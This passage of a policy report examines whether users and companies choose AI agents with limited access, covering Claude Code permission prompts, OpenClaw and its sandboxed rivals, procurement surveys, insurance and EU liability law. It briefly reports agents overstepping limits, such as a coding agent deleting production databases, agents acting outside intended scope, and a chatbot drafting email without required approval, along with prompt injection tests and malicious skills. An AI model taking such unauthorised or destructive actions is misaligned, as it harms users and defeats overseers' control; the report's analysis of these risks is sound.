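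| The user, when an AI reviewer flagged an action | 10.0 | 120 seconds | 53.9% |
| The user's own rules | 10.9 | 129 seconds | 39.6% |

People who wrote their own rules got the least protection. Of their 140 rules, 114 were "ask" rules, and these users usually approved the agent's requests. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, users approved 133 when prompted, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

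"Ask" only postpones the decision until the user is busy with something else, though it looks like a cautious compromise. People in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so they are unlikely to notice the difference and demand something better.

The result was similar without the rule-writers Yan recruited late. But the gap between the rule-writers and the people with an AI reviewer could be due to chance once the analysis corrects for multiple comparisons. The experiment also doesn't show why the rule-writers said yes more often.

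The AI reviewer's results are the most relevant to Claude Code. The reviewer flagged all seven excessive actions, but it passed each one to the user, who approved it 46% of the time. Blocking everything the reviewer flagged would have stopped all seven, but also three of the 11 actions that the task required. Claude Code's check blocks first, which avoids the problem of users approving excessive actions but makes wrongful refusals matter more.

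After three blocks in a row, Claude Code goes back to asking users for approval. This could bring back the weakness of manual approval, since users have approved 97% of earlier prompts. They may pay more attention when prompts are rare, as the rejected plans suggest, but Anthropic has not published figures on how users respond to these prompts.

### Constant questions or an invisible reviewer

Other agents offer a similar choice. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five products from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. The products mostly either asked for frequent approval or relied on an AI reviewer that users could hardly see or control:

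- ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action covered by a permission, and the researchers found no way to give it in advance.
- ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, offered no permission settings for that browser. It could open Gmail there, although the chat mode needed permission to do so.
- OpenAI's Codex had an automatic reviewer that users could switch on or off, but only for all tools at once.
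- Anthropic's Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking even though the researchers had chosen "Needs approval". They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July.
- Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, gave users no way to withdraw access to a folder from an old session, short of using the operating system's controls or uninstalling the app.

These products change quickly, and the researchers could judge them only from the outside. But the Claude chatbot's behaviour shows a risk of reducing prompts without telling users. Someone who chose "Needs approval" would reasonably believe nothing could happen without a click.

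Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 designs, mostly from academic papers, looking for low effort, precisely defined rules, and enforcement that doesn't depend on an AI model's judgement. Several designs combined two of these, but none fully achieved all three. The researchers think it is technically possible to combine all three, so the lack of a better option in current products doesn't mean that users have rejected one.

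### Rejecting interruptions is not rejecting limits

Claude Code's history is evidence against protecting users with constant permission prompts. In Yan's experiment, people who approved every action took nearly eight seconds per decision. At that pace, the ten daily prompts in the earlier example would cost the user about $165 a year instead of $104, for a benefit of $30. Users who click without reading save time but lose most of the benefit.

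Anthropic's figures on user behaviour show people approving permission prompts, turning them off and stopping plans they dislike. The figures don't show how people respond to a limit on what the agent can access, which users notice only when it blocks a task.

Developers' responses suggest that many would accept limits on an agent's access. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82.2% were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 81.3% when the access had clear bounds. More than half (56.1%) wanted finer control over what agents can use. One respondent wanted to confine agents to selected folders and tools to avoid having to watch them. This would prevent the kind of problem an interviewee described, in which an agent with access to a whole workspace was supposed to change one project but also changed others.

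Many people skipped permissions in Claude Code even though it already offered a sandbox, which is the best argument on the other side. But the sandbox required configuration and interfered with tasks that needed the network, so people may have avoided it because of the setup effort, f, or the lost usefulness, u. Their choice doesn't show how they would treat a limit that takes little setup and loses little usefulness.

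Claude Code now includes a limit that comes closer to deliberately taking less access. When the sandbox is on, commands have no network access by default. Claude names the internet addresses that a command needs, the classifier reviews them, and Claude Code opens the approved ones for that command alone. The user doesn't have to configure each address or answer a prompt. This applies least privilege to individual commands, although the product otherwise has broad access.

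Access to files is looser. The first time Claude tries to read something outside the project folder in auto mode, Claude Code asks whether to allow it. The user can permit all such reads from then on or block them in every future session. Unlike with an "ask" rule, the user isn't asked again after either answer. But a user who says yes, perhaps to finish an urgent job, gives the agent lasting access to files unrelated to the project.

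Anthropic could test whether people object to the stricter setting by turning the block on for a random half of new users, without asking them first. It could then count the failed tasks and the people who removed the block. If few people removed it, that might be partly inertia, but the agent would evidently still be useful enough with less access. If many removed it, developers' stated wish for clear bounds would seem much less relevant to what they buy.

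## OpenClaw and its restricted rivals

In 2026, developers could get several open-source agents with clear bounds for free, but OpenClaw, by far the most popular open-source agent, took wide access.

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published OpenClaw in November 2025 as Warelay and renamed it several times before settling on OpenClaw on January 30, 2026. It runs on the user's own computer, takes requests through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, and works with whichever language model the user chooses. Trend Micro's *Viral AI, Invisible Risks* describes an agent that can run commands, operate a browser, change files, send email and, if the user allows it, make payments. It also remembers earlier conversations. OpenClaw doesn't require users to confirm its actions, whereas ChatGPT's agent usually asks before it sends an email and refuses to make bank transfers.

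People mostly measure OpenClaw's popularity by its GitHub stars, which are public bookmarks that users add to a project. It passed 100,000 stars around the end of January. By February 15 it had 196,000 stars and 600 contributors, according to Willison (2026), and by late March it had 336,000 stars. That spring it became the most-starred software project on GitHub.

### What went wrong

Some of the security problems let strangers reach the agent. In early 2026, a critical flaw let attackers take over a copy of OpenClaw if its user visited a malicious website, according to ScriptByAI's *7 Best OpenClaw Alternatives for Safe & Local AI Agents* (2026). In March, nine more vulnerabilities became public within four days, the worst rated 9.9 out of 10. *OpenClaw vs Hermes Agent* (2026) reports that Shadowserver, a non-profit that scans the internet for insecure systems, found over 135,000 exposed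 copies in 82 countries, though attackers had not necessarily broken into them.

Other problems came from *skills*, add-ons that teach the agent new tasks. The security firm Koi Security found 341 malicious skills in OpenClaw's public registry in the first quarter of 2026, and OpenClaw then began checking submissions. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Fortune (2026) that users could also give the agent more authority than they realised.

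OpenClaw's code has since held up better under inspection. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that the security company Trail of Bits confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two of them serious and none critical, and that the developers released fixes. In one recurring fault, permissions did not carry over correctly when the agent handled a request in several steps. Fixing such faults does not remove the main risk, which is prompt injection. Trend Micro argues that even a flawlessly configured copy would be open to it, because the agent acts on its own and has broad permissions.

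Most OpenClaw users on Reddit seem to have talked about things other than security. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) examined more than 25,000 posts from OpenClaw forums there and kept 162, or about 0.6%, as relevant to security. The researchers may have excluded some relevant posts, but the share is close to the 0.5% of Android app reviews that mentioned security or privacy.

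### Three ways to restrict the agent

| Agent | First published | Main restriction | GitHub stars, May 21, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | November 2025 | None by default on the commands it runs | 373,616 |
| ZeroClaw | February 2026 | One working folder, with approval for riskier actions | 31,500 |
| NanoClaw | January 2026 | A separate container for each chat group | 29,143 |
| NemoClaw | March 2026 | A sandbox around OpenClaw, with approved websites | 20,571 |

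NanoClaw runs each agent in a *container*, an isolated part of the computer that holds only the folders the user chooses. Each WhatsApp group gets its own container, so an agent in a family chat can't open files from a work chat. Containers restrict access to files better than access to accounts, because an agent can still send email if the user connects an email account to it.

ZeroClaw keeps the agent inside one folder and blocks 14 system directories. According to a copy of ZeroClaw's project description, by default medium-risk actions need the user's approval and high-risk ones are blocked, though users can switch these checks off. ZeroClaw's best-known selling point is its low hardware cost, not safety. OSSInsight's *116,000 Stars in 8 Weeks* (2026) quotes the claim that it "runs on $10 hardware", so some of its GitHub stars probably came from people who wanted a small, cheap agent.

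Nvidia's NemoClaw is more a wrapper than a rival, because it runs OpenClaw itself inside a sandbox. A policy file limits which folders and internet addresses the agent can use. Nvidia's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026) lists GitHub, Telegram and Anthropic's models among the allowed addresses. The sandbox blocks requests to any other address until the user approves them.

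### How many people use them

GitHub stars measure attention. A person can star a project after reading a news story and never install it, or use it every day without having a GitHub account.

Downloads seem to be a closer measure of use, and OpenClaw had 5.3 million in one week of May. But the count includes automated tests and updates, and OpenClaw published 62 releases in 30 days, or about 14 a week. If every copy had downloaded every release, that week's downloads would have come from about 370,000 copies. The true number could be lower because of the automated tests, or higher because many people update less often. *OpenClaw vs Hermes Agent* has no download figures for the three restricted agents.

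On March 26, OpenClaw had 13 times as many stars as NanoClaw but only 7.5 times as many *forks*, which are personal copies of a project's code. Fork counts probably overstate NanoClaw's relative popularity, because its users change settings by editing the code and so have more reason to copy it.

The best available measure of activity is the amount of text that agents process through OpenRouter, a service that connects apps to many companies' language models. On May 21, OpenClaw processed 173 billion tokens (short pieces of text) through the service, and none of the restricted agents was among the top 20 apps. The ranking is weak evidence about NanoClaw, which ran on Claude Code at the time and didn't need OpenRouter. OpenRouter also lists only apps that agree to be identified, and it may count OpenClaw sessions inside NemoClaw as OpenClaw.

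### Growth slowed for everyone

Bad publicity did not stop OpenClaw at first. Security researchers were criticising it in Fortune by February 12, yet between February 15 and March 26 it gained about 25,000 stars a week. Growth then fell sharply. If people had been leaving for something safer, NanoClaw should have gained on it. Star counts from OSSInsight, *OpenClaw vs Hermes Agent* and OpenAlternative give these weekly averages:

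| Period in 2026 | New OpenClaw stars a week | New NanoClaw stars a week |
|---|---|---|
| Start of February to March 26 | About 31,000 | About 3,300 |
| March 26 to May 21 | 4,700 | 460 |
| May 21 to September 9 | 980 | 100 |

Weekly star gains for both projects fell by about 97%, and OpenClaw kept gaining nine or ten stars for every one NanoClaw gained. By the start of November, NanoClaw was adding 69 stars a week, according to Star History's *nanocoai/nanoclaw* (2026). The novelty of personal agents may have worn off, or the security news may have put people off the whole category. *OpenClaw vs Hermes Agent* also links the slowdown to a subscription cutoff in April. There was no visible shift from OpenClaw, the open agent, to NanoClaw, the contained one.

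### Did users prefer access to safety?

All four agents are free, so p in the buyer's condition is zero and price can't explain the gap. But OpenClaw differed from its rivals in much more than access, so the gap doesn't show that people compared the two kinds of agent and chose access.

OpenClaw's head start explains less of its popularity than it seems to. It had about 100,000 stars when NanoClaw appeared, and it won most of its stars afterwards, in open competition. The early lead could still have mattered, because well-known projects attract more attention. But Hermes Agent, a later rival that the AI company Nous Research launched in February, passed OpenClaw in daily use on OpenRouter by May 10, and by May 21 it was processing 458 billion tokens a day.

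Hermes Agent advertised its memory and its ability to learn from past tasks. It also asked for approval before sensitive actions and had no publicly disclosed vulnerabilities at the time, so safety may have helped it attract users. However, the most upvoted complaints about OpenClaw on Reddit were about faulty updates, forgotten instructions and time lost on setup. People who switched were apparently looking mainly for an agent that worked better.

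OpenClaw also connected to more services. By May it worked with over 50 messaging platforms and had 44,000 skills, while NanoClaw had started with WhatsApp alone. A Telegram user could have picked OpenClaw without thinking about access. Publicity also helped. OpenClaw had more than 2 million visitors in one week, according to NVIDIA's *Nemotron Labs*, and Willison noted that a Super Bowl commercial had vaguely featured it. The advertiser promised an easy version with tighter security, so at least one seller thought restraint would appeal to a mass audience.

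Ease of setup is a weaker explanation. NanoClaw needed container software and Claude Code, which would have deterred beginners, but OpenClaw was hard to install as well.

NemoClaw comes closest to isolating the effect of access, because it runs the same agent as OpenClaw. In May it had 5.5% as many stars. But it arrived later, and people had to install and learn a second product, so the low figure could reflect that effort rather than an objection to the sandbox.

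OpenClaw's developers could test these explanations with an experiment when people install the program. A third of new users, chosen at random, would get today's setup. Another third would choose between full access and a ready-to-use sandbox with the same skills. The rest would get the same choice, plus one line on what each version can read. If few people turn on the sandbox today but many pick it when it takes one click, effort was the obstacle. If the extra line leads many more to pick it, people hadn't understood what they were granting. The case that users prefer full access would be strong only if most of the last group chose it and still had it a month later. The 205 simulated attacks in *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) could show how much protection the sandbox users gained.

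### What OpenClaw changed

OpenClaw has tightened some of its defaults. IT-Huset's *Phase 3 — Security* reports that a February release cut the layers of helper agents an agent could create from three to two. Under the current settings described in OpenClaw's *Security*, an ordinary installation accepts connections only from the same computer. On most messaging apps, a stranger who writes to the agent receives a pairing code instead of an answer, and the agent works in a group chat only if that chat has been approved. Versions packaged for containers are still open to the network by default.

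These defaults restrict who can reach the agent, but OpenClaw has done much less to limit the agent's own access. According to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, the sandbox is off by default and commands run on the user's computer without permission prompts. OpenClaw's developers have called the lack of prompts "intentional UX" (user experience). Version 2.0, released in August, made installation easier but left the sandbox off and stored passwords unencrypted, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026).

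The same developers advise users to "start with the smallest access that still works". They publish a configuration that blocks commands and file access, and anyone can copy it in about a minute. A limited-access OpenClaw is therefore already free to anyone who looks for it, but the evidence on defaults suggests that most users won't.

OpenClaw has also added an optional automatic reviewer like Claude Code's, except that it passes doubtful commands to the user instead of blocking them. OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO* says the developers are "not changing the default today" but may do so if the reviewer proves useful. Even as the default, the reviewer would limit the agent's actions but not its access.

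Companies are also pushing for more secure agents. Steinberger writes on OpenClaw's blog that businesses using the agent now help secure it, and OpenAI runs similar agents internally with a sandbox and automatic review.

OpenClaw has a practical reason to leave its sandbox off by default. The standard sandbox has no network connection, so turning it on for everyone would break any command that needs one. NemoClaw's approach, which allows connections to a list of approved addresses, would break fewer commands. If OpenClaw adopted something similar as its default, it could protect far more people than its rivals have, much as WhatsApp did with encryption. In May, OpenClaw had more than four times as many stars as the three restricted agents combined, though stars are a poor measure of users. Even if half its users turned the sandbox off, the rest would probably outnumber everyone who had chosen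 a restricted agent.

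## Company buyers, insurers and liability law

People who install an agent at home mainly risk their own files and accounts. A company risks its customers' records, its trade secrets and its own money, and it employs people to prevent such losses. A company should therefore put a higher value on b, the reduction in expected loss, in the buyer's condition b > u + f + p.

The people involved in a company's purchase have different interests. The sales manager who wants the agent benefits from its work, while the security team has to explain any leak. Whether the company buys a limited-access agent depends partly on which decisions each of them controls.

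### How a company buys an agent

In a typical large company, a department tries an agent and asks to buy it. The security team sends the supplier a questionnaire and asks for an independent audit report, often a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm assesses the supplier's security controls. Lawyers negotiate what the supplier may do with the company's data and how much it will pay if something goes wrong. Suppliers often cap this liability at about a year's fees. Administrators then connect the agent to the company's systems and choose which tools employees can use with it.

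A limited-access agent has its best chance of winning over a company buyer during the security review, because each extra system usually needs approval from whoever is responsible for it. An agent that uses only the travel-booking system might need one approval and could start work weeks earlier than one that also reads email, personnel files and invoices, which might need four.

The audit is less help, because it covers how well the supplier protects its own systems, not how much access its agent takes. The company can also buy a broad-access agent and restrict it. Anthropic lets administrators set Claude Code's permission mode for the whole organisation and list actions the agent must never take, and companies can restrict OpenClaw by running it inside Nvidia's NemoClaw. Restraint is then a setting that the company can relax whenever a department complains.

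Employees may also go around the process and connect an unapproved agent if the approved one can't do a job. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, 54% of organisations reported having between one and 100 unapproved agents.

### What companies say and what they allow

Companies' stated and revealed preferences differ much as consumers' do. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports an October survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70% of whom said their organisation let AI take actions that would have required human approval a year earlier. While 84% claimed to know how AI systems accessed their data, only 49% could see and audit every action an agent took. About a quarter had found an agent accessing data it shouldn't have.

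Most respondents agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat. Yet only a quarter listed explicitly defining what an agent may do as one of their two main controls, making it the least chosen option. Raghu Nandakumara, an executive at Illumio, says this is because companies don't want to disrupt a useful agent. He says they plan to restrict it once they understand it better, but rarely do.

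Zorz's article relies on Nandakumara to interpret the results, which suggests that Illumio paid for the survey. Illumio sells software that restricts which of a company's systems can communicate, so it benefits if companies think they have too few limits. The 70% figure is also about approval rather than access. A company could stop requiring approvals because it had confined the agent, as some Claude Code users may have done.

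Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) measured behaviour instead of opinions. It covers 2.4 million users of business applications who held 3.6 billion permissions, or about 1,500 each. Over 90 days, workers used less than 4% of their permissions, close to the Microsoft figure for cloud permissions. Oso sells software for managing permissions, including a product for agents. Its sample seems to come from its own customers, and one section of the published report still contains placeholder text.

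Oso counts a permission as used even if a worker with access to 500 sales records opens only one, so the unused share of individual records could be higher. But 90 days is too short to capture annual jobs such as closing the accounts. The result still suggests that an agent could do most of a worker's ordinary tasks with a small fraction of the worker's access, if someone could identify in advance what access those tasks need.

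Many companies evidently believe they already limit their agents to the access they need. Cequence, which sells security for agents, sponsored a survey by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates in which 94% were confident that they did this, but only 33% gave agents least-privilege access. TechInformed reports that 65% of the 202 organisations surveyed had seen an agent act outside its intended scope, and 29% had suffered a measurable effect.

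Such incidents rarely stop a purchase. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* reports that 2.5% of organisations had paused deployment over risk or governance concerns. If that figure comes from the same survey, as it appears to, about 59 organisations had been harmed and five had paused. The survey covered only organisations that were deploying or evaluating agents, so it would have missed any that had given up on them.

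### Permissions computed for each task

Someone has to decide which permissions each task needs. In Noyan's full design, the small model that reads task descriptions is one of three checks, and an agent receives a permission only if all three allow it:

- A fixed list sets what each department may ever use.
- The model predicts which permissions the task needs.
- A set of rules removes risky combinations, such as reading a database and contacting outside websites, unless company policy lets that department do both.

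Each of the 15 permissions was worth one to three points depending on its risk, for a total of 31. Noyan trained the model on 500 of the study's invented office tasks and tested it on the other 100. The table compares it with Claude Haiku 4.5 and a simple statistical method based on word counts. The last two columns are illustrative, not part of the study, and assume 10,000 tasks a year. They show what the missing permissions would cost if each affected task led to a 30-second request to an employee at $60 an hour (50 cents), or if it failed and the company lost $5 of work.

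| Who sets the permissions | Tasks given too much access | Tasks given too little | Yearly cost if the agent asks | Yearly cost if the task fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-count method | 33% | 43% | $2,150 | $21,500 |
| Small trained model | 23% | 21% | $1,050 | $10,500 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 11% | $550 | $5,500 |

Suppose a broad-access agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a $500,000 loss, and per-task limits cut that chance to 0.25%. The expected annual loss falls from $5,000 to $1,250, so b, the reduction in expected loss, is $3,750. Either model would be worth using if the agent could ask for the access it lacked, but not if the tasks simply failed. The company would need a failure rate of 7.5% to break even with failed tasks.

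Restraint could therefore already cost a company as little as five to ten cents a task. Nearly all of that comes from withholding the wrong permissions, so better predictions would lower it further. The computing adds little because the small model, which Noyan trained in about 14 minutes on one graphics chip, can run on the company's own machines.

Noyan prefers the small model because a security check should lean towards refusal. A company that pays for the interruptions might still choose Haiku, whose excess access averaged only 1.12 of the 31 risk points per task, compared with 0.63 for the small model.

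Neither met the standard Noyan set before the experiments, which required that fewer than 10% of tasks lack a permission they needed and that at least 90% of granted permissions be needed. No setting achieved both. A fixed list of approved recipients for outside email would have reduced the share of tasks lacking a permission from 21% to 18% for the small model, but the remaining errors were spread across a dozen permissions and had no such simple fix.

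Fixed rules against risky combinations did worse when Noyan removed the model that read the task. In three departments, they cut exposure by 11.5% to 13.6% and blocked 6% to 31% of legitimate tasks. The department lists often contained both items in a forbidden pair, so the rules removed one even from tasks that used only that item. An administrator who sets permissions once per department has the same problem.

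The failure estimate could be too low. Noyan inferred the failures from missing permissions without running an agent. The training and test tasks came from the same six invented departments, so a real company's tasks might be harder to predict. None of the tasks was an attack, and an attacker who can alter the task description might get the model to grant more access. Asking the user is easy but brings back the careless approvals seen in Claude Code.

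### What suppliers offer companies

Companies that sell AI to businesses now talk a lot about control. In September 2026, Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct to guide its models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). Under the draft, a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

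The ranking concerns how a model behaves once it has access. It would help a limited-access agent, because a model that accepts failure won't look for another way into a folder it has been denied. But a model could follow the code perfectly and still have access to every system in the company.

In October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, came closer to recommending least privilege when he argued that companies should treat AI models as insider risks. One of his seven proposed rules was to "trust the model the least" (Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*). Companies already limit what a trusted employee can reach, because the employee may make a mistake or lose a password. Nadella also said that companies should not simply rely on model makers' assurances, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency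 Brake’ on Advanced AI* (2026).

Microsoft has a commercial reason to say so, since it sells the software that many companies use to manage accounts and permissions, and it competes with the AI laboratories for customers. Nolan (2026), in *Big Tech’s top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much*, describes several technology executives, including Nadella, who had begun warning companies about how much the laboratories were getting from them. The warning may still be right. A company can lose out when a supplier learns how its business works, a risk that home users rarely face.

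When Anthropic made automatic approval the default in Claude Code, it switched enterprise customers later than individuals and small teams so that administrators could review the change. The delay suggests that large customers want a say in how an agent operates, but not necessarily that they want it to have less access. One customer, Garner Health, turned on automatic approval for all 550 employees through its administrator settings.

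A supplier can also argue that its agent is safe despite its access. Anthropic hired the testing company Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt injection attacks ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models with automatic checks on. With permission checks off, 0.09% succeeded on average, compared with 19.03% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access. Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, and OpenAI updated its automatic reviewer soon afterwards.

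Results like these reduce b, because a limit prevents fewer losses when the model already resists most attacks. But if an agent read 1,000 such attacks in a year and each had an independent 0.09% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 59%. The limit on the agent's access would still determine how much a successful attack could reach.

### Do insurers charge less for less access?

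Insurance could reward restraint even if managers ignored it, because an insurer that expects smaller losses can charge a lower premium. So far, insurers have mostly been deciding whether to cover AI at all. According to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026), general business policies long covered AI losses by default because they didn't mention AI, which coverage lawyers call "silent AI".

In January 2026, ISO, which drafts the standard policy wording most American insurers build on, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest, form CG 40 47, removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. The definition includes any trained system that can produce text or code, so it would probably cover most AI agents. A lawyer says in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*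 (Jergler, 2026) that insurers have increasingly asked state regulators for permission to use the forms, but nobody will know how many insurers use them until customers renew their policies.

*AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) reports Erin Kenneally's claim that many companies have lost AI cover without realising it. Kenneally's company aims to sell insurers the evidence they need to price AI risk, so it has a commercial interest in the gap. AI exclusions may also matter less for agents than they seem to, because standard general liability policies don't treat electronic data as tangible property. A company whose agent deletes a database would usually claim on its cyber or professional policy instead.

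BNN Bloomberg's *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026) reports that the cyber insurers MSIG, QBE and Beazley are reviewing their wording, partly because an autonomous agent may not fit the usual definition of an attacker. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) discusses PocketOS, a software company whose production databases were deleted by a coding agent in April 2026. If a company gave its agent permission to delete data, an insurer could argue that nobody broke in. Such a claim might be easier to settle if the company had granted only narrow access, in writing, because anything the agent did beyond it would clearly be unauthorised.

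Armilla, Munich Re and AXA XL sell cover for specific AI failures, such as false outputs. Snape's *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight* (2026) reports that the insurance broker Lockton has warned that autonomous transactions could lead to different underwriting and pricing. NHI Mgmt Group's *Why are insurers paying attention to AI agent privilege management?* says insurers want evidence that companies can control what their agents are allowed to do. There is no good evidence yet that any insurer charges less for an agent with less access.

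The difference matters because each approach changes the buyer's condition in its own way. Take the company with a $3,750 benefit from per-task limits, and let the limits cost it $550 a year in requests:

| Insurance | Benefit the company keeps (b) | Saving on the premium | Do the limits pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI losses excluded | $3,750 | None | Yes |
| Losses above $50,000 covered, same premium for every agent | $375 | None | No |
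| Losses above $50,000 covered, premium based on access | $375 | $3,375 | Yes |

Flat-price insurance removes most of a company's reason to limit its agent's access. A policy that excludes AI agents restores that reason, but the company then has no cover for a booking agent with one tool or for an agent with administrator rights. Only a premium based on access gives the company both insurance and a reason to limit that access.

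Insurers would need to check an agent's access and know how access affects losses. But according to the October survey, about half of organisations can't audit everything their agents do, and Lyons notes that there is little loss history. Insurers also fear that one fault could hit thousands of customers at once. Limiting access wouldn't prevent such a fault, but it would make each claim smaller, which should interest insurers more as claims accumulate.

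Banks often bear the loss when a customer's money disappears. *When An AI Agent Calls Your Insurer, Who Sent It?* (Hinton, 2026) reports that at least five large American banks block outside agents from customer accounts, and that the brokerage Charles Schwab stops Meta's Muse from moving money. A ban on every outside agent gives a careful developer no advantage over a careless one. A bank could instead admit agents whose credentials allow them only to read a balance or make one approved payment.

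### What European product liability law will cover

Courts can also make the developer pay. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers to compensate people harmed by defective products, even when the manufacturers were not negligent. It explicitly counts software as a product, including AI systems used over the internet. Member states must put the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date.

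The injured person must show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true. The developer can't exclude its liability by contract. Its liability also isn't reduced when a hacker exploits a weakness in the product, which should include prompt injection.

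The directive covers only some kinds of damage:

| What an agent does | Can the user claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Turns off the heating, and someone becomes ill from the cold | Yes, for the injury |
| Deletes family photos | Yes, for the lost data |
| Sends savings to a fraudster | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Publishes private messages | Not for the loss of privacy itself, though EU data protection law may help |
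| Deletes a company's customer database | No, because only individuals can claim and the data is professional |

All the "yes" answers assume that a defect caused the harm. The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. That may exempt much of OpenClaw, but a company that builds it into a commercial product can be liable for that product. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability law to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

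Because of these limits, the directive gives developers more reason to remove an agent's power to change things than its power to read. An agent that can delete files or control household devices could cost its developer money in claims. One that can read a whole inbox creates little liability, because the directive mostly doesn't cover leaks and fraud. Company buyers can't claim under the directive and still depend on their contracts.

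Nandakumara told Zorz that the vendor is "never the answer" when an agent causes harm. That is a fair warning to a company whose contract caps the vendor's payment at a year's fees, but it is too broad for European consumers, who can claim compensation from the developer for some injuries.

### How liability moves losses into the price

In the flight-booking example, a broad-access agent causes its user an expected loss of $40 a year and a limited one causes $10. Imagine that the user notices only a sixth of the difference, or $5, and that the limited agent costs the same, shows no prompts and gives up $10 of convenience. The user buys the broad one. A law that makes developers pay would raise the broad agent's price by $40 and the limited agent's by $10, if both pass on the full cost. The comparison becomes:

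| Who pays for the losses | b | u | p | Does the user choose the limited agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user pays for everything | $5 | $10 | $0 | No |
| Developers pay for a tenth | $4.50 | $10 | −$3 | No |
| Developers pay for all the user's losses | $0 | $10 | −$30 | Yes |
| Developers also pay for $20 of extra harm to others | $0 | $10 | −$50 | Yes |

Full liability works here because the user can overlook a risk but will see a price. A user who had noticed the whole $30 from the start would have chosen the limited agent without any liability rule. Full liability also covers harm to other people, such as the user's friends, whose messages the agent reads. Partial liability can be too weak to change the choice, and the European directive may be closer to the second row than to the third, since it leaves out most financial loss.

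Many agents are free, however, so their users would see no price increase. The developer would then have a reason to cut access itself only if the expected payments exceed what it earns from the access.

### The case against relying on liability

A court has to find a defect, and broad access may not be one. If a developer clearly says that its assistant reads every message and the user agrees, the assistant may be as safe as the user was entitled to expect. Nobody knows yet whether European courts will treat unnecessary access as a defect, so developers can't be sure that limiting access will save them money.

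Developers can also reduce their payments without limiting their agents' access, for example by training models to resist attacks or adding an automatic reviewer. If this worked, it would be good for users, perhaps better than an agent that does less. Liability can therefore make agents safer without creating a market for agents that take less access.

Compensation may also make users less careful. Someone who expects the developer to pay for lost photos has less reason to deny the agent access to them. The directive lets courts reduce compensation when the injured person was also at fault, but fault is hard to judge when people approve permissions they don't understand.

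Small developers could suffer most. A large company can spread the cost of a lawsuit over hundreds of millions of users, while a start-up with a careful booking agent may not survive one. Insurance would normally protect the start-up, but another of ISO's optional forms, CG 35 08, excludes injury and property damage caused by generative AI from product liability cover. A start-up whose American insurer adopted that form would have to find specialist cover or bear the risk itself. An extra cost of $25 a customer would cancel most of the $30 advantage that full liability gives the limited agent, and the user in the example would go back to the broad one.

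## Labels, minimum security rules and rules on agents' access

Liability law takes effect only after an agent has caused harm. Governments can also act before a product is sold, either by telling buyers how well it protects them or by banning the least secure products. They have tried both with connected devices, such as cameras, speakers and home routers.

According to Vetrivel, Bouwmeester and colleagues (2024), observers say insecure devices are sold because buyers can't see how secure a product is and because much of the harm falls on other people. Both problems also apply to AI agents.

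### Three ways to regulate connected devices

| | Singapore | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main tool | A label with four levels | Three minimum requirements | Broad security requirements for hardware and software |
| Start | 2020 | April 29, 2024 | Reporting duties on September 11, 2026; most others on December 11, 2027 |
| Compulsory | Only for home routers | Yes | Yes |
| Who checks before the sale | The manufacturer for the lower levels, a laboratory for the upper ones | The manufacturer | The manufacturer, or an outside body for some products |

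Level 1, the lowest level of Singapore's cybersecurity label, covers basics such as a different default password for each device. By mid-February 2026, 870 products had earned a label, according to the digital ministry's *Government to Raise Cybersecurity Labelling Requirements for Residential Routers (Factsheet)* (MDDI, 2026). In 2025, an international operation found that attackers had infected more than 2,700 devices in Singapore, including routers. The government will raise the minimum for home routers from Level 1 to Level 2 by the end of 2027, according to CAICT, a Chinese research institute.

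Singapore told Cybersecurity Magazine that it judges its labelling scheme by how many products carry a label, whether products move up to higher levels and whether shoppers know about it. These measures show that companies and shoppers have noticed the label, but not whether attackers break into labelled devices less often.

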